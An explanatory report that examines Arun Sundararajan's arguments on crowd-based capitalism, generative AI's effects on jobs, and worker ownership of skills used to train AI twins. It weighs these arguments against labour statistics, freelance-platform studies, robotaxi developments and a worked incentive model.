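# Arun Sundararajan on generative AI, automation and the future of jobs

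## The gig-economy thesis behind Sundararajan's views on AI

Arun Sundararajan is a professor at New York University's Stern School of Business who studies how digital technology changes companies and work. He became known for *The Sharing Economy: The End of Employment and the Rise of Crowd-Based Capitalism* (2016), a book on platforms such as Uber and Airbnb. Since ChatGPT brought generative AI (software that produces text, images or code after training on human work) to wide attention, he has written about its effect on jobs, who should own a worker's skills, and training and benefits for people who change occupations. These arguments rest on the book's theory that people who own some of the capital used in their work can keep earning as machines improve, while people who have only labour to sell risk losing their income.

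Economists call a person's skills, knowledge and ways of working *human capital*. AI *augments* workers when it makes them more productive and the business still needs them. It *displaces* them when AI, or a business built on it, removes that need.

Sundararajan has professional ties to the industry he writes about. NYU Stern's profile, *Arun Sundararajan*, lists work with technology companies on strategy, litigation and regulation, two Google faculty awards and occasional angel investing. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that supplies expert witnesses, says technology-industry and federal government clients have retained him. In *Share and Share Alike* (2016), a review of his book for strategy+business, the reporter Lydia DePillis noted that he had cosigned a letter with platform companies asking for a "safe harbor" from employment law while they worked out their business models. The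 Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, funded his 2025 report *Workforce capacity development and occupational transitions with dignity*, and the mortgage company Freddie Mac funded earlier research behind some of its findings. These ties matter most where he argues, as in the 2025 report, that platforms should have lighter duties than employers.

### How crowd-based capitalism works

In the twentieth century, large companies usually hired the workers, owned the equipment and the brand, and sold the result. Sundararajan uses *crowd-based capitalism* to mean an economy in which platforms coordinate many independent producers who do what large employers used to do. In *Crowd-Based Capitalism, Digital Automation, and the Future of Work*, Sundararajan (2018) uses Airbnb to show how platforms and producers divide the work. Airbnb gathers customers, lends hosts a global brand, enforces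 some standards and runs the review system; in 2017 it had over 600 people working on trust and safety. The host supplies the room and runs the business by setting the price, managing bookings, presenting the listing and dealing with guests.

Other platforms work differently. Few customers want to compare individual drivers' prices for a short taxi ride, so the platform sets a standard fare. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people complete tiny online tasks for a few cents each, Sundararajan sees a plain exchange of labour for money. The Brookings report lists other differences, including whether the platform finances production, assigns the customers, provides insurance or escrow, or demands exclusivity. Platform work also shifts risk to the provider. An employer acts as a kind of insurer by paying the same salary in slow and busy weeks, whereas a provider on a platform keeps the revenue,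 less the platform's cut, and earns less when business is slow.

The argument that this would push out regular jobs draws on Ronald Coase's 1937 explanation of why companies exist, which NPR's economics newsletter Planet Money summarised in *Why Hasn’t The Gig Economy Killed Traditional Work?* (2019). Companies keep people on the payroll because finding trustworthy people and negotiating with them over every piece of work is expensive. Smartphones with GPS, online reviews and digital identity checks make it much cheaper for strangers to deal with each other, and freelance marketplaces such as Upwork cut the cost of hiring someone for a single project. Sundararajan therefore expected companies to break full-time jobs into projects and tasks and buy these from outside. He calls the result *non-employment work*, meaning earning a living outside a regular job, for example by freelancing, platform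 work or running a very small business.

In the 2018 essay, Sundararajan gives four reasons why platforms and automation threaten salaried work more together than separately. First, a company can drop contractors faster than employees. Second, to contract work out, a company must first divide a job into separable, well-specified tasks, which machines can take over more easily. Third, independent contractors in the United States have no collective bargaining rights under the National Labor Relations Act, so the threat of automation pushes their pay down further. Fourth, when a machine takes over one task in an ordinary job, the product gets cheaper, customers may buy more of it, and demand can rise for the human tasks that remain. He expects this effect to protect workers less once different people do the tasks separately.

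The essay does not measure any of these effects, though each is plausible. Together they imply that the platform model speeds up the displacement it is supposed to protect people from.

### Ownership as the remedy

Sundararajan proposes making workers owners, because someone who runs a business still receives its income when software takes over part of the labour. In *The Future of Work*, an essay for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Sundararajan (2017) imagines a young lawyer who runs a tiny firm on a legal-services platform instead of taking a job at a large firm. The platform brings in corporate clients and AI does much of the research.

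The claim about inequality builds on Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*. Piketty compares *r*, the average yearly return on capital, with *g*, the growth rate of the economy, which wages roughly follow. When *r* > *g* and owners reinvest their returns, fortunes grow faster than wages. For example, if *r* is 5 percent and *g* is 2 percent, over thirty years a fortune grows about 4.3-fold and a wage about 1.8-fold. Sundararajan infers that inequality falls if more people move from earning wages to owning capital, because more of them then earn *r*.

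That inference does not follow from Piketty's inequality alone. Piketty's *r* is a return on wealth that people already hold. Airbnb can raise what a household earns from a spare room, but the household must already have the room, and part of the host's income is pay for cleaning and answering messages. In a review of *The Sharing Economy*, Daniel Carter raised a related objection using Fiverr, where people sell services such as copy-editing and design, usually for five dollars. These sellers own no capital through the platform, miss out on Piketty's higher returns, and face automation directly. Carter complained that the book did not distinguish such platforms from those that rent out assets.

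The 2018 essay distinguishes capital owners from labour providers and treats the distinction as critical. It also broadens the definition of capital to include the know-how and reputation that providers build up. This only partly helps people who own no spare room, because a host's reputation is stored in Airbnb's review system and the host does not legally own it.

Sundararajan never presented the good outcome as certain. In *Artificial Intelligence, Human Intellectual Autonomy and the Future of Work*, a 2024 essay for the Aspen Institute, he recalls the book's warning that flawed platform governance could worsen inequality. In 2018 he wrote that widespread displacement becomes far more likely if platforms treat the crowd simply as a source of labour. He wanted tax incentives for platforms that give providers shares, antitrust changes to let providers bargain collectively, and provider ownership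 of reputation data so that they could take a good record to a rival platform.

He also admitted that he could not yet say which industries would spread ownership. Short-term accommodation and peer-to-peer retailing had done so, but ride-hailing had not. For driverless cars, he argued, the outcome depends on how many of today's car owners on-demand rides suit. If they suit only about half, a market for private cars survives and people can rent theirs out through a platform. If they suit nearly everyone, large companies are more likely to own the fleets.

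This openness about outcomes fits the position he took in a short New York Times essay. Sundararajan (2016), in *Invest in Technology With Social Benefits*, rejected technological determinism, the view that technology by itself dictates its economic and social effects. He wanted government policy and research money to favour AI that expands human capabilities over AI that substitutes for them, with medical diagnosis and teaching tools as examples. (The stance sits awkwardly beside a subtitle that announces the end of employment.)

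In the same essay, Sundararajan predicted more bluntly that the economy would need less training in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and more in design thinking, entrepreneurship and creativity. He reasoned that machines were catching up with people in cognitive work. Caring, empathy and compassion might also matter more, he added, as the qualities most likely to set people apart from machines. He offered no hiring or wage data to support this, and by 2017 he had softened the prediction to say that students "may need less" STEM training.

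### What happened to employment

In support of his forecast, Sundararajan's 2018 essay cited a finding by the economists Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger that alternative work arrangements accounted for almost all net US employment growth between 2005 and 2015. In January 2019, Katz and Krueger said they had been wrong and blamed inadequate data and the recession, as Sherman (2019) reported for Fortune in *The Gig Economy Never Really Happened, Say the Economists Who Predicted It*.

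Planet Money put the contrary evidence to Sundararajan that March. He answered that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics was undercounting platform work and that its survey questions were clunky. The bureau had estimated that about 1.6 million people, or one percent of the workforce, did such work in 2017. In *Contingent jobs and alternative work arrangements* (2024), it conceded that its 2017 questions about app-based work "did not work as intended", and it replaced them. This supports his criticism of the questions but does not establish an undercount.

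In the same interview he said that full-time employment would "remain resilient", because it offers stability, a steady paycheck and benefits, and because the safety net is designed around it. He still thought platforms were the more efficient way to organise work. This position is much weaker than predicting the end of employment, and harder to test, because it fits both a slow decline in regular jobs and no decline for many years. Planet Money also disputed the efficiency claim, arguing that colleagues inside a company share tools and ideas without negotiating a price each time.

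By 2025 Sundararajan believed that the data had come to support his gig-economy thesis. The Brookings report uses figures from MBO Partners, a firm that connects independent professionals with corporate clients. In these figures, the number of Americans doing some independent work rose from under 39 million in 2020 to over 72 million in 2024, and the number doing it full-time rose from 13.6 million to 27.7 million. He concludes that over 40 percent of the workforce gets at least part of its income from independent work, and he expects such work to become the norm.

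Official figures are very different. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 11.9 million independent contractors in July 2023, or 7.4 percent of employed people (*Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements*, 2024). Adding on-call workers, agency temps and the staff of contract firms brings the share to about a tenth.

Much of the gap comes from definitions. MBO Partners (2024) counts 72.7 million independents, including 36.5 million "occasional" ones, who need to earn money independently only once a month to qualify. Its "full-time" independents work that way for more than 15 hours a week. The bureau's headline count covers only a person's sole or main job, meaning the one that takes the most hours. MBO Partners therefore counts a teacher who drives for Uber two evenings a month as an independent worker, while the bureau's headline figure counts the same teacher as an employee.

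| Source | Whom it counts | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBO Partners | Anyone earning independently at least monthly | 2024 | 72.7 million |
| MBO Partners | Independents working over 15 hours a week | 2024 | 27.7 million |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Independent contractors, main job | July 2023 | 11.9 million |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Independent contractors, second job | July 2023 | 1.9 million |

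Second jobs explain less of the gap than one might expect. When the bureau first asked about them in 2023, it found only 1.9 million more contractors. About 5 percent of employed people told the bureau they held more than one job, while 37 percent of MBO Partners' respondents with a traditional job reported an independent side gig, evidently because many people do not think of a bit of extra income as a job.

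Estimates of platform work also depend on the period covered. *Understanding the Digital Platform Workforce in the US*, which draws on a nationally representative survey, reports that 1.6 percent of adults had done platform work as their primary job in the past week, but 4.4 percent had done some over six months.

Both surveys have weaknesses beyond their definitions. MBO Partners based its count on 6,575 respondents, while the monthly survey that carries the bureau's questions covers about 60,000 households. According to the Gig Economy Data Hub, a reference site on such statistics, online surveys like MBO's probably include too many educated and higher-income workers. MBO Partners also sells services to the market it measures. The bureau relies on people to classify their own work, which they often do incorrectly. Asking follow-up questions about the work arrangement nearly doubles the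 share of workers identified as contractors in their main job, to about 15 percent. Sundararajan is therefore probably right that the official level is too low, though 15 percent is still far below 40 percent.

Trends are a better test of his thesis than levels, and they give it limited support. In the bureau's series, the contractor share was 6.7 percent in 1995, 7.4 percent in 2005, 6.9 percent in 2017 and 7.4 percent in 2023. MBO Partners' series shows one short jump. Sundararajan's 2018 essay cites the firm's estimate of roughly 40 million independents for 2016, and the firm counted 38.2 million in 2020, so the number did not grow during the years of greatest excitement about gig work. It then nearly doubled to 72.1 million by 2023 and has changed little since, reaching 74.9 million in MBO Partners' *The State of Independence 2026* (2026).

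Tax records offer the best evidence in his favour, because they do not depend on how people describe their work. In *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012–2023*, Garin, Jackson and colleagues (2026) counted people who received a 1099 form, the US tax form for income outside a payroll job, from a platform company. The number tripled between 2019 and 2023 to about 5.6 million, though this equals only about 3.5 percent of total employment and includes occasional earners. They also found that the wider group of 1099 freelancers declined over the same period. Platforms have therefore grown much as he predicted, but independent work as a whole has not displaced the regular job.

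Official data should improve. The bureau ran its survey again in 2025 and proposed a revised version for July 2026 in a February 2026 notice, *Proposed Revision of Information Collection*. The new questions on platform work cover the previous four weeks and include people without a job when surveyed, so they should capture more of the occasional work that Sundararajan says the bureau misses.

None of these headline counts separates people who own a business from people who only sell labour through an app, and Sundararajan's case for workers' security under automation depends on that difference. In the closest official figures, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, full-time independent contractors had median weekly earnings of $949 in July 2023, compared with $1,132 for full-time workers in traditional arrangements. Part of that gap reflects different occupations, and earnings are a poor measure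 of what a person owns. Still, the typical full-time contractor did not have the higher income that one might expect from an owner's share of the returns.

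## Which work AI assists and which it replaces

Sundararajan's case for ownership matters most if AI takes over much of the work that people now sell. In spring 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, he argued in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* that generative AI would mostly augment workers, though a few occupations were in immediate danger. By 2025 his list of exposed occupations had grown, and he placed more emphasis on jobs that disappear even though no machine has learned to do them.

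### The 2023 argument

Sundararajan said that most jobs consist of many tasks, so a computer that becomes much better at one of them does not put large numbers of people out of work at once. A paralegal who no longer has to summarise contracts, for example, still has to collect signatures and answer worried clients. He also considered ChatGPT too unreliable to work alone. He called it a "semi-skilled draft generator" and compared it with the AI used in drug discovery, which proposes promising combinations of molecules that people then have to develop into a drug. He expected its accuracy to improve and applied this description only to the near term.

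He also argued that higher productivity expands the need for people. His main example was medical diagnosis. Many parts of the world have too few doctors, so AI that helps more people make assessments would let health systems deal with ailments that now go untreated. In another 2023 interview, The Core's *We Are Just Scratching The Surface*, he made a similar case for financial advice. Human advisers concentrate on wealthy clients because answering a few questions each for many people does not pay, and a language model could serve everyone else. (He thought Americans would trust a machine with their health sooner than with their money, since they are used to taking medical advice from a stranger in a white coat.)

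Sundararajan's argument about demand holds only if demand grows at least as much as output per worker, a condition he did not state. The number of workers an industry needs equals its output divided by the output per worker. If AI doubles the number of scans a radiologist can read, radiologists keep their jobs only if customers want at least twice as many scans. If the price of a scan also halves, employment changes by a factor of 2^(ε−1), where ε is the price elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly customers respond to a lower price. Employment grows by about 41 percent if ε is 1.5 and shrinks by about 29 percent if ε is 0.5. Demand for diagnosis may well grow enough, because so many people go without it, but demand for customer support probably won't, because few people want more contact with a help desk.

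More output can also come without more human work. When AI makes up for a missing doctor, patients benefit, but no doctor is hired. Sundararajan gave a similar example from office work. He said that most business staff depend on someone else to make sense of their data, and that generative AI would let them write simple programs and do it themselves. That would augment the manager who has a question about the data, but take work away from the analyst who used to answer it.

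Sundararajan expected some occupations to suffer. He told The Innovator that people who write simple code for others to assemble into larger systems were "under immediate threat". He told The Core that customer support and the "less thoughtful branches of journalism", such as clickbait, would also suffer, and warned that India was vulnerable because it has a large share of the world's support staff and junior programmers. These jobs lack the variety of tasks that protects other workers, and consist mostly of work that language models already did fairly well, such as producing a first draft, holding a structured conversation or writing a short program. He still recommended teaching children to program, with more emphasis on concepts and less on syntax, and said it was "a little early to make bold predictions" about exactly which jobs would go.

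Sundararajan forecast completely new categories of AI-generated products in art, music and video. The forecast did not cover how many people would earn a living from them.

In 2023 Sundararajan told The Innovator that machines "don't replace humans", but in the same interview he expected tens of millions of Americans to need a new occupation in mid-career over the following twenty years. Both can be true if the economy creates enough new work, but the people whose occupations disappear may not get that work.

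### How a new business model removes jobs

In the 2025 Brookings report, Sundararajan lists more occupations. He expects machines to become good and cheap enough over roughly the next two decades to take over much of the work in customer service, graphic design, legal assistance and long-haul trucking. He adds that even software engineering "may require a lot less human input". In 2023 he had said that, among programmers, only those who wrote simple code were threatened.

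He also describes how people can lose jobs even when no machine takes over their tasks. Self-checkout machines replaced some shop workers, but he argues that online retail displaced many more. Amazon drew customers to a way of shopping that needs no shop assistants, rather than building a machine to do the assistants' work. Online retail also created jobs in warehouses and delivery, but the work is different and often in different places.

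If Sundararajan is right, the usual way of measuring exposure to AI misses part of the danger. Researchers typically break an occupation into its tasks or abilities and rate how well AI can perform them. By that method, a shop assistant in 1995 would have looked quite safe from the internet, which could not fold a shirt or find a customer's size. But displacement by new business models is hard to predict. He names retail, transport, entertainment and education as sectors where digital business models are expanding, but offers no method for telling which occupations they will displace.

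Wu and Sundararajan (2025) note in *Incentives for Digital Twins* that an AI system reproducing one worker's style could help that worker at first and replace them later.

Sundararajan expected most companies to spend "many years ironing out the kinks" before AI substantially reduced their need for people. He saw Klarna, a Swedish payments company that said it had stopped hiring humans, as an exception. Still, he thought generative AI had made it more likely that many people would change occupations within the next decade.

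McKinsey estimated that 8.6 million US workers changed occupations between 2019 and 2022, more than half of them leaving fields highly exposed to digital change, such as food service, sales and office support. Sundararajan cited this as a sign that the transition had begun. But ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so generative AI can explain almost none of these changes. The pandemic, which closed restaurants and offices, is a more obvious cause.

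### Independent work as a fallback

Sundararajan argues in the Brookings report that, with the right policies, independent work "could mitigate rather than exacerbate" the disruption from AI. Much of it is remote, so a displaced worker in a declining town could find clients without moving. In an undated Bloomberg interview, included in NYU Stern's *Professor Arun Sundararajan discusses the impact of technology and automation*, he says the tiny businesses he expects people to own might run partly on AI. He seems to hold a similar view today, since NYU Stern's *Stern in the News* (2026) lists a July 2026 video interview with him titled "AI Is Ushering in the Era of 'Micro-Entrepreneurs.'"

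Freelance marketplaces are a good place to test which work AI replaces, because clients there buy work by the task and can stop at any time. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu studied about 1.4 million job posts on a large global freelancing platform from July 2021 to July 2023. They compared posts for work that AI could readily do, such as writing and coding, with posts for work that depends more on manual effort. After ChatGPT's release, posts in the first group fell by 21 percent relative to the second. Writing posts fell most, by about 30 percent. The researchers applied the same approach to image generators and found that posts for image creation fell by 17 percent.

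These results fit the 2023 forecasts about simple code and cheap writing very well. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that independent work is a refuge, since clients cut back on freelancers within months. However, the study measured job posts rather than hires, and it covers only roughly the first eight months after ChatGPT appeared, when clients may have been experimenting.

On the supply side, researchers from Wharton, NYU Stern and Upwork analysed millions of Upwork records from before and after ChatGPT's launch. Murray (2025), in *How Are Freelancers Adapting to Gen AI?*, reports that new freelancers joined in large numbers and that established ones changed how they worked to stay competitive. This gives Sundararajan some support, because the platform did absorb newcomers. But if more people compete for fewer posts in fields such as writing, many will earn less. His argument requires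 displaced workers to find enough paid work on the platform to live on, and neither study followed people who had lost a job to see whether they did.

Klarna is a somewhat more encouraging case. In early 2024 the company announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and that Klarna was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. The company kept the assistant and wanted the new recruits to work remotely and log in when needed, in what he called an "Uber type of setup".

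Klarna, which Sundararajan had singled out for its speed, also had problems to fix, which supports his caution about timing and his older prediction that companies would buy work in smaller pieces. However, the work that returned was less secure, and an agent who logs in for a few hours to answer Klarna's customers owns no more of the business than a salaried agent did.

For years, driving for Uber has been among the easiest ways to earn money after losing a job, but robotaxis may take away that fallback. In The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026), Uber warns that robotaxis could mean "less work for many drivers over the long run", including people who use platform work as a safety net. Earlier, in May 2025, the company's autonomous vehicle chief, Andrew Macdonald, was "almost certain" that Uber would have more drivers in ten years, according to Slashdot's *Uber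 Expects More Drivers Amid Robotaxi Push*. He expected people to give up their own cars and take more rides, with robotaxis dominating city centres and human drivers covering outlying areas, airport runs and extreme weather.

The two statements are compatible because they cover different periods. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, expects robots of some kind to handle most of the company's trips in 15 to 20 years but probably not in ten, according to Business Chief's *How Waymo's CEO Thinks Robotaxis Can Impact Job Creation*. Macdonald's argument is the same one Sundararajan made about diagnosis, and it depends on the same condition, that demand for rides grows faster than robots take them over.

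Robotaxi fleets are still small. Fortune (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the number of robotaxis in the United States will grow from 1,500 in 2025 to about 35,000 in 2030, when they could have 8 percent of the ride-share market. In November 2026, Uber and its partners Nuro and Lucid began testing cars without safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area, ahead of a commercial launch in early 2027. Gil (2026), in *Uber’s Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area*, says the original plan was for at least 20,000 vehicles over six years. Uber has more than 9.5 million contractors worldwide, according to Fortune (2026), or about 475 for each planned vehicle, though a robotaxi can operate for far longer hours than a person who drives in the evenings.

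Drivers in particular cities could be affected much sooner. Self-driving taxis arrived in September 2026 in London, where nearly 15,000 people drive black cabs and 105,000 drive private-hire cars. The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026) emphasises that the job losses would fall heavily on immigrants.

Robotaxis create some jobs. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, denies that they are eliminating human work, arguing that people have to change tyres and calibrate sensors. Landymore (2026), in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*, describes former Lyft drivers who now clean and service Waymo's cars. In Sundararajan's theory this is a step backwards, because a Lyft driver brings a car to the business as well as labour, while someone who cleans a Waymo brings only labour. Uber's plan for a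 dedicated fleet also looks more like the future he feared in 2018, in which large companies own the cars, than the one in which households rent theirs out.

### The forecasts against the evidence of 2026

Sundararajan's broadest forecast, that AI would not quickly put masses of people out of work, has held. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that its economists "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasts this with chief executive Dario Amodei's warning of a white-collar bloodbath. An AI company has reasons to play down job losses, but outside economists have reached similar conclusions. A 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research describes the effects so far as more nuanced than an "AI jobs apocalypse",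 though national totals may hide pockets of disruption. *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, published in Chicago Booth Review in November 2026, gives an explanation close to Sundararajan's, that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

Young workers are the group AI is most likely to be replacing. Researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab use records from the payroll company ADP that cover more than 26 million US workers. Their latest result, given by Laurent (2026) in *AI and Entry-Level Jobs*, is that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI is 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed work. The gap has widened since the first version of the study in August 2025. In that version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of software developers in this age group had fallen by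 nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022, and they saw a similar pattern in customer service. Sundararajan had named both kinds of work in 2023.

Economists disagree about how much of this AI caused. A Brookings research review compares the Stanford results with two studies that found different patterns. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) used the government's Current Population Survey and found that unemployment rose less in occupations with more exposure to AI. Their sample is much smaller, so it is hard to study narrow age groups. The survey also classifies unemployed people by their last job, so graduates who never got a first job do not count towards any occupation. For that reason, the two findings conflict less than they seem to. Iscenko and Millet (2026) raise a harder problem for the AI explanation. They found that job postings did fall more in exposed occupations, but the fall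 began in 2022, and ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year. Interest rates also rose steeply in 2022, which could have slowed hiring in technology and other exposed fields.

OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) quotes the economist David Deming, who partly blames remote work for young workers' trouble finding jobs. He says a junior employee who works from home is worth less to a company, and a company that hires remotely can find senior people all over the country. The University of Chicago economist Anders Humlum adds that if AI were replacing junior staff, the companies that rely on it most should be hiring fewer of them. He points to a study of more than 21,000 US firms by Ramp, a financial software company, and Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. It found that entry-level head count grew by 12 percent at the firms that invested most in AI.

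That is useful evidence against simple automation inside those firms, but much weaker evidence against displacement in general. Successful companies can afford both more AI and more staff, so the growth may have little to do with AI. In Sundararajan's retail example, shops lost jobs while Amazon was hiring. If firms that use a lot of AI win customers from their rivals, a comparison of head counts would show growth at those firms and losses at companies that had bought little AI.

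On balance, his warning about simple coding and customer support looks right. The freelance data and the Stanford payroll data support it, although they do not show how much of the decline among young employees comes from AI. AI's effect on new graduates in general is less clear. SIEPR puts their unemployment rate at 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points, and attributes the difficult market only partly to AI.

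Sundararajan was too cautious about how skilled AI's work would be. "Semi-skilled draft generator" was a fair description in spring 2023, but it does not fit the systems of late 2026. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, said in October 2026 that if he ran the council today and had to choose between current AI systems and 20 staff members who had PhDs or were working towards them, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI. Friends and former colleagues objected, and he concedes in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026) that he may be wrong. Still, he was talking about expert economic analysis, which takes much more skill than the clickbait and code snippets of the 2023 interviews. Furman also worries about the people who learn by doing such work, a problem that Sundararajan's argument about bundles of tasks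 does not address. A senior economist's job may survive because it includes judgement that AI lacks, but the economist acquired that judgement in a junior job that AI can now do.

Layoffs are weak evidence either way, because companies choose how to explain them. NYU Stern (2025) quotes Robert Seamans, Sundararajan's colleague there, who sees "a little bit of smoke and mirrors" when large companies blame AI for layoffs or reduced hiring. A company that over-hired or lost customers may prefer to blame technology. Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School thinks AI does cause job losses, but often indirectly. In Columbia Business School's *AI Investment Is Driving Job Losses Through Budget Reallocation* (2026), he explains that companies move money to AI projects from other functions. Sundararajan's two routes don't cover this case, because an employee can lose a job this way even though no AI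 system does that employee's work and no rival has a better business model.

His prediction that most firms would need many years cannot yet be judged, because fewer than two have passed. According to SIEPR, human resources executives told researchers that they see AI's influence more in merged roles and in positions they choose not to fill. These changes accumulate slowly and without announcement, so a company could come to need considerably fewer people before any layoffs were recorded.

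It is also too early to say whether cheaper diagnosis will lead to more medical jobs, or whether independent work can support the people AI displaces. To answer the second question, researchers would have to track individual workers who leave jobs exposed to AI and record what they earn afterwards, including income from platforms. Head counts, job postings and payroll records each show only one side of that move.

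## Who should own the skills that AI learns from workers

In 2018 Sundararajan counted know-how as a form of capital that independent workers could build up. By August 2024 he was worried that AI could take it from them. In the Aspen essay, he argues that a person's body of work is now also a "blueprint" for a machine that reproduces part of their talent. Anyone can already train a model to write like a favourite author, and he expects the same in other kinds of work. Recordings of a skilled foundry worker's movements could train a robot, and cameras on a surgeon's wrists could supply data for robotic surgery. A star salesperson's emails, Slack messages and calls could train a system that lets new hires copy the salesperson's tactics without learning them. An AI system trained on one person's work is an *AI twin*.

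Something close to the sales example has already happened in customer support. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that learned from the conversations of successful support workers and then advised more than 5,000 of their colleagues. Productivity rose by 15 percent on average, and novices gained most.

Sundararajan fears that if people have no claim on the blueprint, skills will become cheap and a few owners will control them. People would then earn less from what they learn and have less reason to learn it. He adds that AI developers would suffer too, because models trained on too little human work can deteriorate, a problem known as *model collapse*. Chen and Meng (2026) raise a similar concern about concentration in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*. In their formal model, generative AI narrows the gap between good and mediocre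 workers while value moves to assets that few people own.

### New rights and the problem of attribution

Sundararajan offers two remedies. Lawmakers could extend ownership from a person's works to some of the skill or style behind them, or they could require a market in which workers get a capital share in systems trained exclusively on their data. A surgeon, for example, might then agree to train a machine and retire on the returns. In 2016 he argued for spreading capital, and here he applies that argument to the worker's own skill.

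Copyright protects a particular expression, such as the text of a novel, but not the author's style or method. Sundararajan accepts that innovation benefits from some imitation, which is the reason for this limit, but he thinks the law was not designed for machines that can quickly replicate a specific person. He does not say where the law should now draw the line. A right over style could also restrict young painters who learn by imitating older ones, unless lawmakers limited it to machines.

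Employees have an even weaker claim than artists. US law generally gives them no explicit rights over data from their work, as *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) explains. Under the "work for hire" doctrine, the employer owns what they produce on the job, which would include the salesperson's emails. Lawmakers wrote that doctrine with reports and designs in mind, not recordings of how someone works.

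Likeness has somewhat more protection than style. Ekelhart and colleagues note that publicity and personality rights can matter when a digital replica imitates an identifiable person, though they describe the copyright questions around AI training as unsettled. In 2023 the Screen Actors Guild won a contract clause that stops studios from training AI avatars on film recordings without consent, but it does not protect workers outside the contract, such as salespeople. European data law helps a little more, since it lets people move personal data they have provided from one service to another, though not what a system has inferred from that data.

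Sundararajan concedes that a capital share may be difficult in practice, because it may be hard to work out how much one person's data contributed to a system's output, and harder still to write a contract about it. Ekelhart and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a support worker who corrects an AI's reply. The company logs the correction and turns it into a pair of answers, one better and one worse. It uses many such pairs to tune a model that it later builds into a new assistant. The log entry can still be traced to the worker, but once the correction has become a tiny change in the model's weights, nobody can reliably measure its effect or remove it.

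The difficulty is smaller for a true AI twin. A company can keep one person's training in a separate add-on to a general model and delete it as a unit, though it would still have to decide how much of the twin's value comes from the person rather than the general model. But for the pooled systems that many companies are more likely to build, estimating each worker's share would be close to guesswork. Ekelhart and colleagues want companies to record each person's contributions as they are made, because reconstructing them later is much harder.

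### When a worker gains from training an AI twin

Sundararajan's essay assumes that ownership affects what people will contribute. In their 2025 model, Wu and Sundararajan work out when a worker without ownership would train a twin. The employer offers a trainable twin, the worker decides how much to train it, and the employer then either offers the worker a contract or uses the twin alone.

The task either succeeds or fails. It succeeds with probability *p*₁ if the worker makes an effort alongside the twin, and with the lower probability *p*₀ if the twin works alone. Effort costs the worker *c*, and success is worth *S* more to the employer than failure. The employer sees the result but not the effort, so it pays only for success. If the payment is *t*, a worker who makes the effort expects *p*₁*t* − *c*, while one who leaves everything to the twin expects *p*₀*t*. The smallest payment that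 makes effort worthwhile is therefore

*t* = *c* / (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

After subtracting the cost of effort, the worker has an expected surplus of *c* × *p*₀ / (*p*₁ − *p*₀). The employer keeps the worker if *p*₁(*S* − *t*) is at least *p*₀*S*, the value of using the twin alone. Rearranged, the condition is

*S*(1 − *p*₀/*p*₁) ≥ *t*.

The following invented numbers compare a worker who does no training with two kinds of training.

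| | *p*₁ | *p*₀ | *c* | Pay for success | Worker's surplus | Worker kept if *S* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.80 | 0.40 | 10 | 25 | 10 | 50 |
| Training that mainly helps the worker | 0.95 | 0.45 | 8 | 16 | 7.2 | about 30 |
| Training that mainly helps the twin | 0.90 | 0.60 | 9 | 30 | 18 | 90 |

The worker refuses training that mainly helps the worker, even though it makes the work easier, success almost certain and the job safer. The worker's surplus would fall from 10 to 7.2, because the employer can pay less when effort requires a smaller reward and success is better evidence that the worker made an effort.

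Training that mainly helps the twin raises the surplus to 18. Success is now weaker evidence that the worker tried, so the employer has to offer a bigger reward for effort. If *S* is 100, the employer earns 63 with the worker and 60 with the twin alone, so it keeps the worker. If *S* is 80, it earns 45 with the worker and 48 with the twin alone, so it replaces the worker. A worker who foresees this will stop training the twin before it gets that good.

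The refusal lowers total value. At *S* = 100, the rejected training would have produced 87 after the cost of effort, compared with 81 for the training the worker accepts and 70 for none. This supports Sundararajan's view that AI and workers could both gain from better terms, since a worker with a share of the extra value would have a reason to agree.

Wu and Sundararajan connect the numbers to three features of a task:

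- *Editability* is how easily the worker can change the AI's output to reach the desired quality. In the model, training lowers *c* faster when editability is high.
- *Verifiability* is how well a manager without the worker's expertise can judge the output. When it is high, the manager can use the twin alone, so training raises *p*₀ faster relative to *p*₁.
- *Quality importance* is *S*, the difference in value between a good result and a bad one.

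Workers have the strongest incentive to train a twin when its output is easy to verify but hard to edit. If quality also matters a great deal, they are protected from replacement. A small drop in quality could do terrible harm in robotic surgery but hardly matters in a picture for a blog post. The fall in freelance image work after image generators appeared fits this prediction.

One of the paper's examples is confusing. Wu and Sundararajan suggest that an investment banking analyst will be more willing to improve an AI system if the bank still needs the analyst to vouch for the result. But that is a case of low verifiability, and in their equations a worker refuses to improve the system when verifiability is low. They also list financial modelling as a task that is hard to verify.

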